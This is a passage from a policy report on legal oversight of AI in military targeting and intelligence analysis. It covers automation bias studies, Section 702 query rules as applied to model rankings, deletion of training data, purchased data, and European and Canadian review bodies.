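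These numbers do not describe the Iran campaign, because staff can clear many fixed targets in advance and a lawyer can review 30 similar radar sites together. Time is shortest for targets that appear during the fighting. The Pentagon's AI chief told the House Armed Services Committee in May that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staff must work through decisions.

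An army could respond by hiring more lawyers, and Article 82 arguably requires it to. Advisers must be available "when necessary", and a tool that multiplies nominations by ten makes them necessary more often. Without more lawyers, each file would get a tenth of the time. The army could also cap the number of nominations the software may pass on in a day, which would slow the army down but leave enough time for a real check.

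### Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Tests of models alone cannot show how much time or independence a reviewer needs. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that such tests reveal little about people who work under stress in a military hierarchy. It adds that many language models are optimised to keep users engaged, which can encourage users to defer to them. Experiments on people who receive machine advice have mostly involved members of the public.

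*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, came closest to simulating a targeting decision. Participants controlled an armed drone and briefly saw a series of targets, each marked with a friend or enemy symbol. One target then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify it and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed it. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, no better than chance.

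The setting exaggerates the problem in one respect, because participants had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion, while an officer normally has a file. But an officer who spends 20 seconds on the check, or whose file contains little except the model's output, is closer to the participants' position.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course meant to prevent overreliance could therefore move military reviewers into the group that trusts the software most.

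Automation bias was known long before modern AI. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people performed a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, although they also had accurate instruments. People working without the aid responded correctly 97% of the time. Automation bias has also killed people in war. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen.

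None of the experiments tested legal advisers, who may be harder to persuade because their job is to look for weaknesses in a file. A useful trial would give working targeting staff realistic files with known errors. It would vary the time allowed and whether reviewers see the model's output before or after they form a view.

### The September 2026 hearing and the case for AI in verification

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Much of the testimony concerned this final check. According to C4ISRNET's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person approving a strike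 often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked lawmakers to consider not only how autonomous a system is but also whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its output later. These questions apply equally to a program that only nominates targets. Chapa also called for specialised training for targeting personnel. The commission can publicise such proposals, but it has no power to act on bills.

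Supporters of AI in targeting answer that people miss things too. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once headed Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can. That speed is a good reason to use AI for finding information, but it does not ensure that a person will check the results well, and it produces more results to check.

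The argument is better for software that looks for reasons to hold fire. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the American research organisation CNA proposed such uses in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), including comparing the latest images of a site with those behind the original estimate of civilian harm and alerting staff to changes. When checking a target file, such a tool could flag a new playground, or a no-strike entry that nobody has updated for years. A false alarm would take an analyst a few minutes to check. But staff might treat the absence of an alarm as proof that no civilians are present, when the software may be unable to detect them. Commands should therefore use such a tool in addition to the human check, without shortening that check.

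### American military lawyers since 2025

These safeguards depend on advisers who feel free to object. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought new leaders for the legal corps of all three military departments. He said he did not want military lawyers to act as "roadblocks". Hegseth had long argued that overly cautious legal advice endangers soldiers. In a September 2025 speech to senior officers, he promised to end "overbearing rules of engagement". Former military lawyers objected that advisers might now hesitate to tell a commander that a planned strike was illegal.

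Federal law still forbids department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of each service's judge advocate general and of the judge advocates who serve with units. The law did not prevent Hegseth from replacing the top judge advocates, and a lawyer in a field headquarters may take that as a warning even without an order.

Staffing changes could also weaken these checks. In September 2025, Hegseth approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department to serve as temporary immigration judges. During 2025 the Pentagon also moved to cut the offices that helped commands prevent and investigate civilian harm, whose specialists could give legal advisers the information they need about civilians. Commands do not publish how often their lawyers object to a target or commanders overrule them, so outsiders cannot measure the effect of these changes on individual strikes.

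## United States intelligence oversight and AI analysis

Most target files begin as intelligence, and American law regulates how agencies collect, search, keep and share intelligence, whether or not an attack follows. The law covers much less of the analysis in between, which agencies are handing to AI models.

### The rules and the people who enforce them

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, is the basic charter of the American intelligence agencies. It lets them collect, keep and share information about US persons (broadly, citizens, permanent residents and American organisations) only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Agencies carry out much of their interception abroad under this order alone, without needing a court's permission.

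The procedures for the Defense Department's intelligence units are in Manual 5240.01, which the department rewrote in 2016. Under the manual, information counts as collected as soon as a unit receives it, even if nobody has looked at it. Analysts then generally have up to five years to decide whether deliberately collected information about a US person meets the test for permanent retention. A separate, partly classified annex governs intercepted communications.

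The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must normally show a judge of this court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for individual orders when the target is a foreigner abroad. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the court instead approves a yearly certification, along with procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching what the agencies have collected. American email and phone companies must then hand over the targets' communications, including any messages that Americans exchanged with them.

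Intelligence agencies must report breaches to several bodies. Defense Department personnel must report any "questionable intelligence activity", meaning one they have reason to believe may break the law, an executive order or department policy. These reports go to a senior oversight official and then to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small group of presidential advisers. The surveillance court's rules require the government to tell the judge immediately when it discovers that it has not complied with an order. Agencies must also keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures. The committees work mostly in private, and their main power is over laws and budgets.

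The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with five seats, reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and has access to classified files. It needs three members for a quorum, and President Trump's dismissals in January 2025 left it with one. Two of the dismissed members were still contesting their removal in court in November 2026, according to *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026). The Board can still publish reports, and in a 2026 report on Section 702 it found that the agencies had kept a high rate of compliance in choosing targets. But unless new members have restored the quorum, it cannot take the formal decisions that a full investigation of an AI tool would need.

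### Section 702 after its expiry date

Section 702 of FISA was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it to 12 June, then let it lapse after members failed to agree on whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Collection has continued because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. The court had approved a new one-year certification on 17 March, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports a Brennan Center calculation that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027.

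The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, and the government says more than 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on the collection (Michigan Public, 2026). In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it to the annual defence bill without a full debate, and asked for a court order before any search for Americans' private messages. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

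If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the certification expires. Two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order would probably weaken oversight of AI analysis, because the surveillance court has no general power to approve or supervise collection that rests only on an executive order, and the search rules it oversees are the most detailed the agencies have published.

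### Directives on AI

In June 2026, a Trump memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 framework, which contained the clearest rules on AI in intelligence analysis. Under the framework, using AI to classify someone as a suspected terrorist was a high-impact use that required testing and human oversight. The framework also banned intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they carried a sufficient warning. Its replacement does not appear to have been made public.

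Intelligence Community Directive 505, from January 2025, assigns responsibility for AI across the agencies. It is unclear how much of it remains in force, because the June memorandum also withdrew guidance associated with Biden's policy. The agencies adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, but these are broad aims. Directive 203, an older directive on analytic standards, may be more useful in practice because it requires analysts to explain the quality of their sources and the uncertainty of their judgements, whatever tools they used.

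### When a model's search counts as a query

Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is looking for people who help a foreign network buy missile parts. A model searches stored emails collected under Section 702 and returns 40 names, ranked by how likely each person is to be involved. The ninth is a US citizen in Ohio who wrote to one of the targets.

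Many of the legal requirements depend on whether the analyst has run a query, and whether it was about a US person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out the standard for all ordinary queries. The person running one must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have "a specific factual basis" for expecting to find it, and must tailor the search to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily. Further requirements apply if a search term identifies a US person. At the NSA, a lawyer must approve the term before anyone uses it to search the content of messages. At the FBI, staff must write down their reasons and, except in emergencies, get approval from a lawyer or supervisor. The Justice Department later reviews every such query by the FBI, NSA and CIA.

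These safeguards therefore depend on what an agency counts as a search term. In its querying procedures, the NSA (2024) defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Section 702 information from its systems. This definition suits an analyst who types an email address into a search box, but it is a poor fit for a model that reads everything and picks out whatever resembles a pattern.

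| What happens | Is it a query about a US person? |
|---|---|
| The analyst types in the Ohio citizen's email address | Yes |
| The analyst sorts the results of an earlier search by date | No |
| The analyst searches for a foreign target, then filters the results down to the citizen's messages | Reportedly yes, under a March 2026 ruling that the government appealed |
| The analyst asks the model who is helping the network, without naming anyone | Probably a query, but no term identifies a US person |
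| The model ranks everyone overnight, without a request, and displays the list | Unclear |

The NSA's procedures partly address the last case. They exempt "processing", which includes actions that a machine starts in order to identify, label or organise information. The exemption doesn't cover an action that presents information for a person to inspect, or one in which the machine "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for intelligence analysis without human inspection. The ranked list is excluded on both grounds, so the agency cannot call it processing. It isn't necessarily a query either, because nobody may have used a term to retrieve anything. A model that scans without being asked can therefore fall outside both definitions.

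The FBI's *Section 702 Querying Procedures* (2024) create a similar difficulty. Under these procedures, sorting the results of a query by their attributes, for example by date or time, is not a new query. But a model produces a suspicion score by comparing a message with many others, so ranking by score does more than sort by information already in the message. An agency lawyer could still argue that the score is another attribute.

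The FBI and the Justice Department have already disagreed over what counts as a query in software much simpler than AI. An FBI tool let users pick a participant from a list and read that person's exchanges with foreign targets. The FBI did not treat this as a query, but Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was one, with the participant's account as the search term. The FBI then switched the tool off. The department could not determine whether the earlier searches had followed the rules because it had no access to the historical data.

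The problem returned in March 2026, when the court reportedly ruled that narrowing results to an American's messages turns a search for a foreign target into a US-person query, and that agencies must rebuild their filters. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) attributes these details to the *New York Times*. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reports that the Justice Department decided to appeal, and no outcome appears to be public.

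If the reported ruling stands, opening the Ohio citizen's messages from the model's list should count as a US-person query, because the analyst is choosing a particular American just as someone using a filter does. Creating the list is harder to classify, because the search produced the citizen's name rather than starting from it.

An analyst who needs approval to go further must also state facts, and a score is weak evidence by itself. A lawyer can check a statement that a person asked a target for the price of a restricted gyroscope, but has nothing to check in a statement that the model rates that person at 0.87. The procedures do not state whether a score can supply the required factual basis, but because they require specific facts, there is reason to make the analyst cite the messages behind the score.

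### What the compliance figures leave out

The agencies defend their record by citing the safeguards Congress tightened in 2024. ODNI, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, lists Justice Department review of every FBI query about a US person within 180 days, a second review by the bureau's own auditors and zero tolerance for wilful misconduct. Of the 4,732 such queries covered by notices the court had received by March 2025, only 31, or 0.66%, broke the querying standard. FBI searches also fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

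These figures include only searches that someone recognised as queries. The Brennan Center for Justice notes that nobody audited the searches made through the FBI's filter, so the reported improvement is hard to trust. It adds that the NSA and CIA reportedly use similar tools. AI could make the undercount much larger. If an agency treats a model's rankings as analysis rather than as queries, the model could sort thousands of Americans by suspicion without adding one search to the published total.

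Analysts can also misjudge nationality, and the stricter rules apply only once they recognise that a search term identifies a US person. In one quarterly report, the FBI counted 2,275 US-person queries, along with 56 searches that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving a US person. An email address often doesn't indicate its owner's citizenship, so an analyst who gets a list of 40 addresses from a model has to make many more guesses.

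Outsiders also cannot be sure that the rules they read are the ones the agencies apply. The March 2026 opinion is still secret. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The leaders of his committee had asked for its release by 15 May. The government's 180-day period for reviewing such rulings for release ended on 13 September, according to *Senators* (2026), a summary of reporting by *WIRED*, and EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that Wyden has also warned about a different classified opinion. Either opinion could affect how agencies classify AI searches.

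Congress could close the gap in the definition of a query without mentioning AI. S. 4738, a Senate bill, would define a query as the use of "any technique, whether manual or automated", to detect or retrieve Section 702 information. This would clearly cover the overnight ranking, but it is too broad, because spam filters and programs that remove duplicates also detect things. Lawmakers would need to keep an exemption for routine processing, and the NSA's two conditions for losing that exemption would be a good starting point.

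If courts required a warrant to search intelligence data for Americans, an agency would gain much more from classifying a model's output as something other than a query. In a 2025 ruling in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal trial judge in New York became the first to hold that some searches for Americans in Section 702 data require a warrant, unless an exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes the case as on appeal for the second time. The surveillance court, by contrast, judges the reasonableness of the programme as a whole.

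### The inference as information about a US person

The agency already held several emails from the Ohio citizen, and the model added a claim that this person probably helps a missile network. Manual 5240.01 defines US-person information as information reasonably likely to identify a specific US person, alone or in combination with other information. The list entry containing this claim clearly meets that definition, whether or not the claim is true, so the rules on keeping and sharing US-person information apply to it.

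The rules on collection are harder to apply. The manual treats information as collected when a unit receives it, but the agency generated this claim itself. A unit that lawfully held every email could therefore argue that it collected nothing new, even though it now knows, or thinks it knows, something that no email contains. The published texts do not resolve this inference problem.

Information about US persons must pass a stricter test before an agency shares it. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to a threat such as terrorism, but information about a US person must be necessary to the country's ability to protect against that threat. The surveillance court found one set of search procedures deficient in 2025 partly because they did not spell out this difference. A model trained to find anything relevant to missile purchases would apply the looser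 test to everyone it flags. Someone must then apply the stricter test to any US person before the name leaves the agency, normally by asking whether the recipient needs to know who the person is.

These rules do not require the agency to send the model's error rate along with the name. The directive on analytic standards comes closest, because a report that states a suspicion without stating its uncertainty would breach it. But the directive covers finished analysis, and a list that one system passes to another may never become a report. If a military headquarters imports the list, a US citizen could appear in a target database as a suspect with no record that the suspicion came from a model's score.

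### Training on data that must be deleted

The FBI must generally delete unreviewed raw Section 702 information five years after the certification that authorized its collection expires. For emails collected under the current certification, that deadline would be March 2032. The FBI may indefinitely keep information that an analyst has found to be foreign intelligence.

Whether AI undermines this limit depends on how an agency uses the model. Some systems look up stored messages each time someone asks a question, and they can no longer find a message once the agency deletes it from the store and the index. Training, however, adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and deleting the messages afterwards does not change those numbers back. Most of what remains is general, such as the vocabulary of arms dealers, but some of it may be specific. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues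 recovered more than 600 memorised passages from the language model GPT-2, some containing people's names and contact details.

A deletion rule written for records does not obviously cover such a model. No published rule appears to state whether a model trained on raw intercepts is itself raw information, or whether asking it about the Ohio citizen in 2035 would retrieve anything "located in an NSA system". Agencies could reasonably keep a model that learned only to tell Arabic from Persian, but a model that can recite an American's email after the deadline defeats the purpose of the limit, and an agency should treat it as holding the email. There is a precedent in American consumer law, where the Federal Trade Commission in 2021 made the photo company Everalbum delete the algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos.

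Deletion often fails even when no model has been trained on the data. A coding error in a 2020 software update stopped an FBI system from automatically deleting emails and chats that had no attachments, and the bureau improperly kept about 72 million items, some of them collected under Section 702. In a case closer to AI, an automatic alert marked certain messages as empty to help staff manage their work, but the deletion software could treat any marked message as reviewed and keep it longer. The FBI could not determine how much it had kept too long because it could not distinguish automatic marks from human ones. A model that labels every message it reads could trigger the same fault on a far larger scale, so the first safeguard is a record of which labels came from a machine.

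### Which errors an agency must report

Suppose an AI model flags an Ohio citizen who turns out to be an ordinary seller of bicycle parts. Wrong leads are common in intelligence work and break no rule by themselves, so nobody has to report this one to the surveillance court or the Intelligence Oversight Board. The citizen will probably never hear of it either, because the government has to give notice only if it plans to use the surveillance as evidence in a legal proceeding.

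The duty to report begins when someone breaks a rule. It would apply if the analyst opened the citizen's messages without a required approval, or if the agency shared the name without a valid reason. Intent does not matter. The government notified the court about the faulty FBI alert even though the cause was a software problem and, in the court's view, the alert probably did little harm. The government would also have to report a model that systematically failed to apply search limits.

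The rules thus make a single unauthorised search reportable, but they don't directly require agencies to report a model's error rate, even if a third of the Americans it flags are flagged wrongly. A high error rate could become reportable indirectly if it meant that analysts had no factual basis for their searches, or if the agency's own AI policy set a limit. It might also amount to a "significant intelligence failure", which must be reported to the congressional committees, but the agency judges what is significant. Agencies could fix this without new legislation by logging each flag of a US person, recording whether it proved correct and reporting the error rates to the court with the compliance figures they already send. Inspectors general could use the same logs.

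### Data bought from brokers

The agencies can avoid the surveillance court by buying data. Companies sell records of where phones have been, what people browse and whom they know, mostly for advertising. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in a 2021 memorandum that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for data it buys.

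Manual 5240.01 supports the purchase of commercial data, because its definition of publicly available information includes anything that members of the public can buy. Units may collect such information about US persons if they reasonably believe it necessary for an authorised mission. A 2024 framework for all the intelligence agencies added safeguards for purchases of sensitive data, such as documenting why an agency needs the data and limiting access to it. The framework did not require a court order, and a later Director of National Intelligence can rewrite it.

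A single location record may reveal little, and analyzing millions of them used to take so much work that people were protected in practice. AI removes most of that work. In the hypothetical case, the agency could match the 40 names with purchased phone data and find that the Ohio citizen once spent a night at the same hotel as a target, and the model would move the citizen up the list. No judge would have reviewed the purchase, and the rules for Section 702 queries would not apply to a search of the purchased records alone.

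In an April speech published as *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA* (2026), Wyden told the Senate that the FBI director had confirmed the bureau buys Americans' location data. He had also asked leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse information about Americans from bulk surveillance, and none denied it. Wyden's bill would require a warrant to deliberately read Americans' messages and stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

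The agencies' best argument against a ban on buying such records is that foreign governments and private detectives can buy them too, so a ban would put only American agencies at a disadvantage. But a private detective cannot combine the records with intercepted emails or put someone on a watchlist. This difference justifies stricter rules for the government, particularly when it combines purchased data with data it obtained under legal limits.

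### Whether a machine intrudes less than a person

Some defenders of automated surveillance argue that software does not invade privacy at all. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made this argument in the *Washington Post* in 2005. He argued that a computer is not a sentient being and that its sifting keeps intelligence officers from reading most private data. On this view, if a model searched a million emails and showed an analyst 200, the people who wrote the other 999,800 would lose little if nobody read those emails.

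Kevin Bankston and Amie Stepanovich replied in *When Robot Eyes Are Watching You* (2014) that automated scanning of messages can violate privacy whether or not a person reads the results. In the Ohio example, no human needs to read the citizen's emails for the score to exist, and another program can use the score to choose whom to monitor next. People may also write less freely if they know that software assesses every message. European courts have treated automated analysis as an intrusion in its own right. The NSA's procedures partly reflect this view, since they withdraw the processing exemption when a machine uses its results for analysis without human inspection.

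No agency has enough analysts to read all million emails, as Posner's comparison requires. Without the model, most would have sat unread until the deletion date, and the citizen's name would never have come up. The model intrudes less on each message but affects many more people. That is a reason to let software discard irrelevant messages freely and to apply the query rules as soon as it singles out an American.

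## Intelligence oversight of AI in Europe and Canada

American intelligence rules mainly govern queries and how long agencies keep data. European courts go further by treating automated analysis as an intrusion that needs its own justification, even when the agency already holds the data lawfully. Independent bodies in Europe and Canada can inspect classified systems, though many can only recommend changes.

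### Safeguards at every stage of bulk interception

In bulk interception, an agency copies large streams of communications and then searches them. On 25 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the British and Swedish bulk interception regimes in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* and *Centrum för Rättvisa v Sweden*. The Court held that the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights allows bulk interception only with "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, the agency must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise the operation and be able to review it afterwards.

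The European Court of Human Rights described four stages of bulk interception, with the intrusion on privacy growing at each one. The agency intercepts communications and briefly stores them, applies selectors (search terms such as an email address), has analysts examine the results, and finally keeps, uses or shares what they find. The Court ruled against both the United Kingdom and Sweden. In the British system, a minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception, the warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and staff could use selectors linked to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

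Neither judgment dealt with a machine-learning model that selects what analysts read. A model that scans a million intercepted messages and passes 200 to an analyst does the job of the selectors, so the safeguards for selection should apply to it, but they are hard to transfer. The authorising body must at least know the types of selectors, and a model trained on examples may have no list of terms. To avoid approving a search whose criteria nobody can state, a judge would need an equivalent description of what the model is meant to select, which data it was trained on and how often it picks irrelevant messages.

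The Court also expects agencies to keep detailed records at each stage. For the 200 messages, that should mean recording the model's version, each message's score and the minimum score needed for a message to reach an analyst. If the analyst then uses a name from those messages to search for everything that person wrote, the rule on selectors linked to an individual clearly applies.

The Court considers safeguards most important at the end of the process, when analysts study a particular person. This gives some support to Richard Posner's argument that sifting by software does not invade privacy. But the Court also said that automatic processing of personal data increases the need for safeguards.

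In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on French rules that made telecom companies run automated analysis on their customers' traffic and location data. The court allowed such analysis only when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time and under binding independent review. A human must also re-examine each positive result before the state takes any measure against the person identified. In 2022, the court ruled that the EU directive on airline passenger data does not allow self-learning systems that change their assessment criteria without human intervention. That ruling interpreted only the directive, so it does not prohibit such systems throughout intelligence work.

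### The German ruling on police data analysis

On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg law that let police link and analyse their stored data with software, and found a similar law in Hesse unconstitutional. Police in Hesse were already running thousands of searches a year on a platform built with Palantir software. The court held that automatically analysing data the police had collected for other purposes could produce new knowledge about a person, and was therefore an intrusion in addition to the original collection.

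That weight depends on the data and the method. Looking up a known suspect's car in one register intrudes little, while an open-ended search of many databases for unusual patterns, or a program that rates how dangerous people are, intrudes far more. If the law allows these more intrusive methods, police may use them only to protect especially important interests, such as life, and only when facts point to an identifiable danger. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and the methods. The two laws did neither adequately. The court added that police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, because officers may be unable to trace how these systems reach their results.

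The central argument also applies to intelligence agencies, since a model that combines their files also creates new knowledge, but the threshold is different. In a 2022 ruling on Bavaria's domestic intelligence agency, the court allowed such agencies to start surveillance earlier than police because they cannot arrest or search anyone, but it limited what they may pass to authorities that can. In a 2020 ruling on a counter-terrorism database shared by police and intelligence agencies, the court held that data mining for intelligence purposes had to be necessary to investigate a particular activity or group that called for surveillance. A model that ranks everyone in a database overnight, with no particular group in view, would probably fail that test.

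The lower threshold for intelligence agencies makes sense because they cannot themselves act against a person, but that reason weakens if an agency sends its list straight to a military headquarters for targeting. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also held, in a 2020 case on the country's foreign intelligence service, that German fundamental rights protect foreigners abroad from the service's surveillance. There is therefore a good argument that German lawmakers must set stricter conditions for passing on a model's output for use in attacks, although none of these rulings decided that point.

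### What the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention leave out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk AI, including some systems that police use. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. The Act's requirements therefore do not apply to a targeting model built only for an army.

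The EU AI Act exempts AI systems only insofar as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same analysis program to police forces and an intelligence agency, the company must meet the Act's requirements for that program, but the agency's own use remains exempt. If the agency later lends an exempt system to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. Oversight bodies could ask for the documents a supplier prepared for its civilian customers, which would at least show how the program performed in another setting.

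The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law, including human rights obligations. The national security exclusion does not affect the 2021 judgments, because the European Convention on Human Rights applies to intelligence agencies, and a state that cites national security to justify an intrusion must defend that justification. Neither exclusion releases a state from the law of armed conflict.

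### National oversight bodies

Because the AI-specific instruments do not apply to intelligence work, national bodies provide the practical checks. Bodies that decide before an operation usually have binding powers, but most of those that inspect it afterward do not.

| Country | Body | When it acts | Do its decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Judicial Commissioners | Before most warrants take effect | Yes, though a minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider a refusal |
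| United Kingdom | Inspectors of the Commissioner's office | After use | No, they recommend changes |
| Netherlands | TIB, a review board | Before the use of most special powers | Yes |
| Netherlands | CTIVD's oversight department | During and after use | Mostly no, but yes on certain hacking and bulk-data decisions |
| Canada | Intelligence Commissioner | Before certain authorisations take effect | Yes |
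| Canada | NSIRA | After use | No |

This division suits phone taps, because a judge can assess their main features in advance. A model's errors often appear only in use, when the bodies best placed to find them can usually only recommend a remedy. Courts can sometimes order one. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, for example, can quash warrants and order agencies to destroy data, but someone normally has to bring a complaint first.

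**The United Kingdom.** The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, heads the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO oversees more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). For the most intrusive powers, a minister issues the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it.

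The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 changed the rules on bulk personal datasets, which are collections of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence agencies. A lighter regime now covers datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Once a Judicial Commissioner approves a category of these datasets, the agency can add datasets that fit it without a separate judicial decision on each.

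The government's draft code of practice suggested that using a dataset to build and test machine-learning models could be relevant to whether the dataset qualified. IPCO agreed in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* (2025) that the use matters, but warned that a model's purpose could count against the dataset qualifying. IPCO is right, because public social media posts might train a program to recognise Welsh or one to infer people's religion, and the second use changes what the people who wrote them could reasonably expect. IPCO had also objected to how the agencies defined some categories in early draft applications.

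Another new regime requires a warrant when an agency examines a dataset that someone else holds. IPCO concedes that auditing this access may be technically impossible, or undesirable because the records would reveal to the dataset's holder whom the agency is interested in. If a model ran thousands of such searches, inspectors might have few records to check.

IPCO's work on AI is at an early stage. In March 2025, it defined its interest in AI, which includes whether the technology increases the number of people that authorities can investigate (IPCO, 2025). The definition covers AI features inside ordinary software as well as purpose-built tools. IPCO's panel of technical experts published an aid for judging whether a model is proportionate. The aid covers the model's life from concept to the use of its results, but IPCO says it does not replace the legal test of proportionality. Inspectors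 now refer to the definition when asking authorities how they use AI, which the annual report describes as an effort to understand current practice.

Dutch oversight has produced more concrete findings. The TIB checks whether requests to use special powers, such as hacking, are lawful, and reports reviewing 4,615 requests in 2025. The CTIVD then supervises the civilian service, AIVD, and its military counterpart, MIVD. It has direct access to their systems, and their staff must answer its questions.

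In June 2026 the CTIVD adopted *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), a report on how the services handle bulk datasets. Some departments used such data for "support" work without applying the rules on retention, data reduction and access. The CTIVD gives improving models as an example of support work. It accepted that separating these staff from the intelligence teams limited the harm to privacy, but it found no legal basis for the exemption and called the practice unlawful. This reasoning covers data used to develop a model even if no analyst ever sees it, whereas the American rules on retention do not clearly address training.

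The CTIVD found no sign of improper algorithms in the cases it examined. This is weak evidence about AI, because staff in those cases looked up specific details, such as a phone number, rather than searching for patterns. The services' logs showed who had queried data, but often not whether that person had the right authorisation at the time. The logs also did not distinguish searches from later processing, so a supervisor could not rely on them to trace what a model did with the data.

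In the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), two ministers accepted most of the recommendations. They conceded that the support exemption had no legal basis, promised to address it in a planned new intelligence act, and proposed talks with the CTIVD about the interim. They rejected a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together, arguing that each dataset's own contents should determine who may use it and that joint assessment would very probably push datasets that intrude very little on privacy into a stricter regime.

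That defence is reasonable for looking up names one register at a time, but not for a model that processes all the registers at once, because, as the German court recognised, combining them causes the intrusion. The services could avoid the ministers' problem by assessing each analysis instead of reclassifying every dataset. A company register would keep its light regime, but a model that combined it with travel records and phone locations would need its own approval.

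The CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence watchdog, announced an exploratory inquiry into AI and automated data analysis in autumn 2025. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), it aims to map how the Dutch services use AI and the risks to citizens, then decide whether to investigate the legality of those uses. No results appear to be public yet. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom points out in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026) that the CTIVD has criticised the services' handling of bulk data before. This repeated criticism is an argument for giving the CTIVD more binding powers. Since July 2024 it has been able to stop the services from extending the period in which they may use some bulk datasets, and it could apply this power to data that feeds a model.

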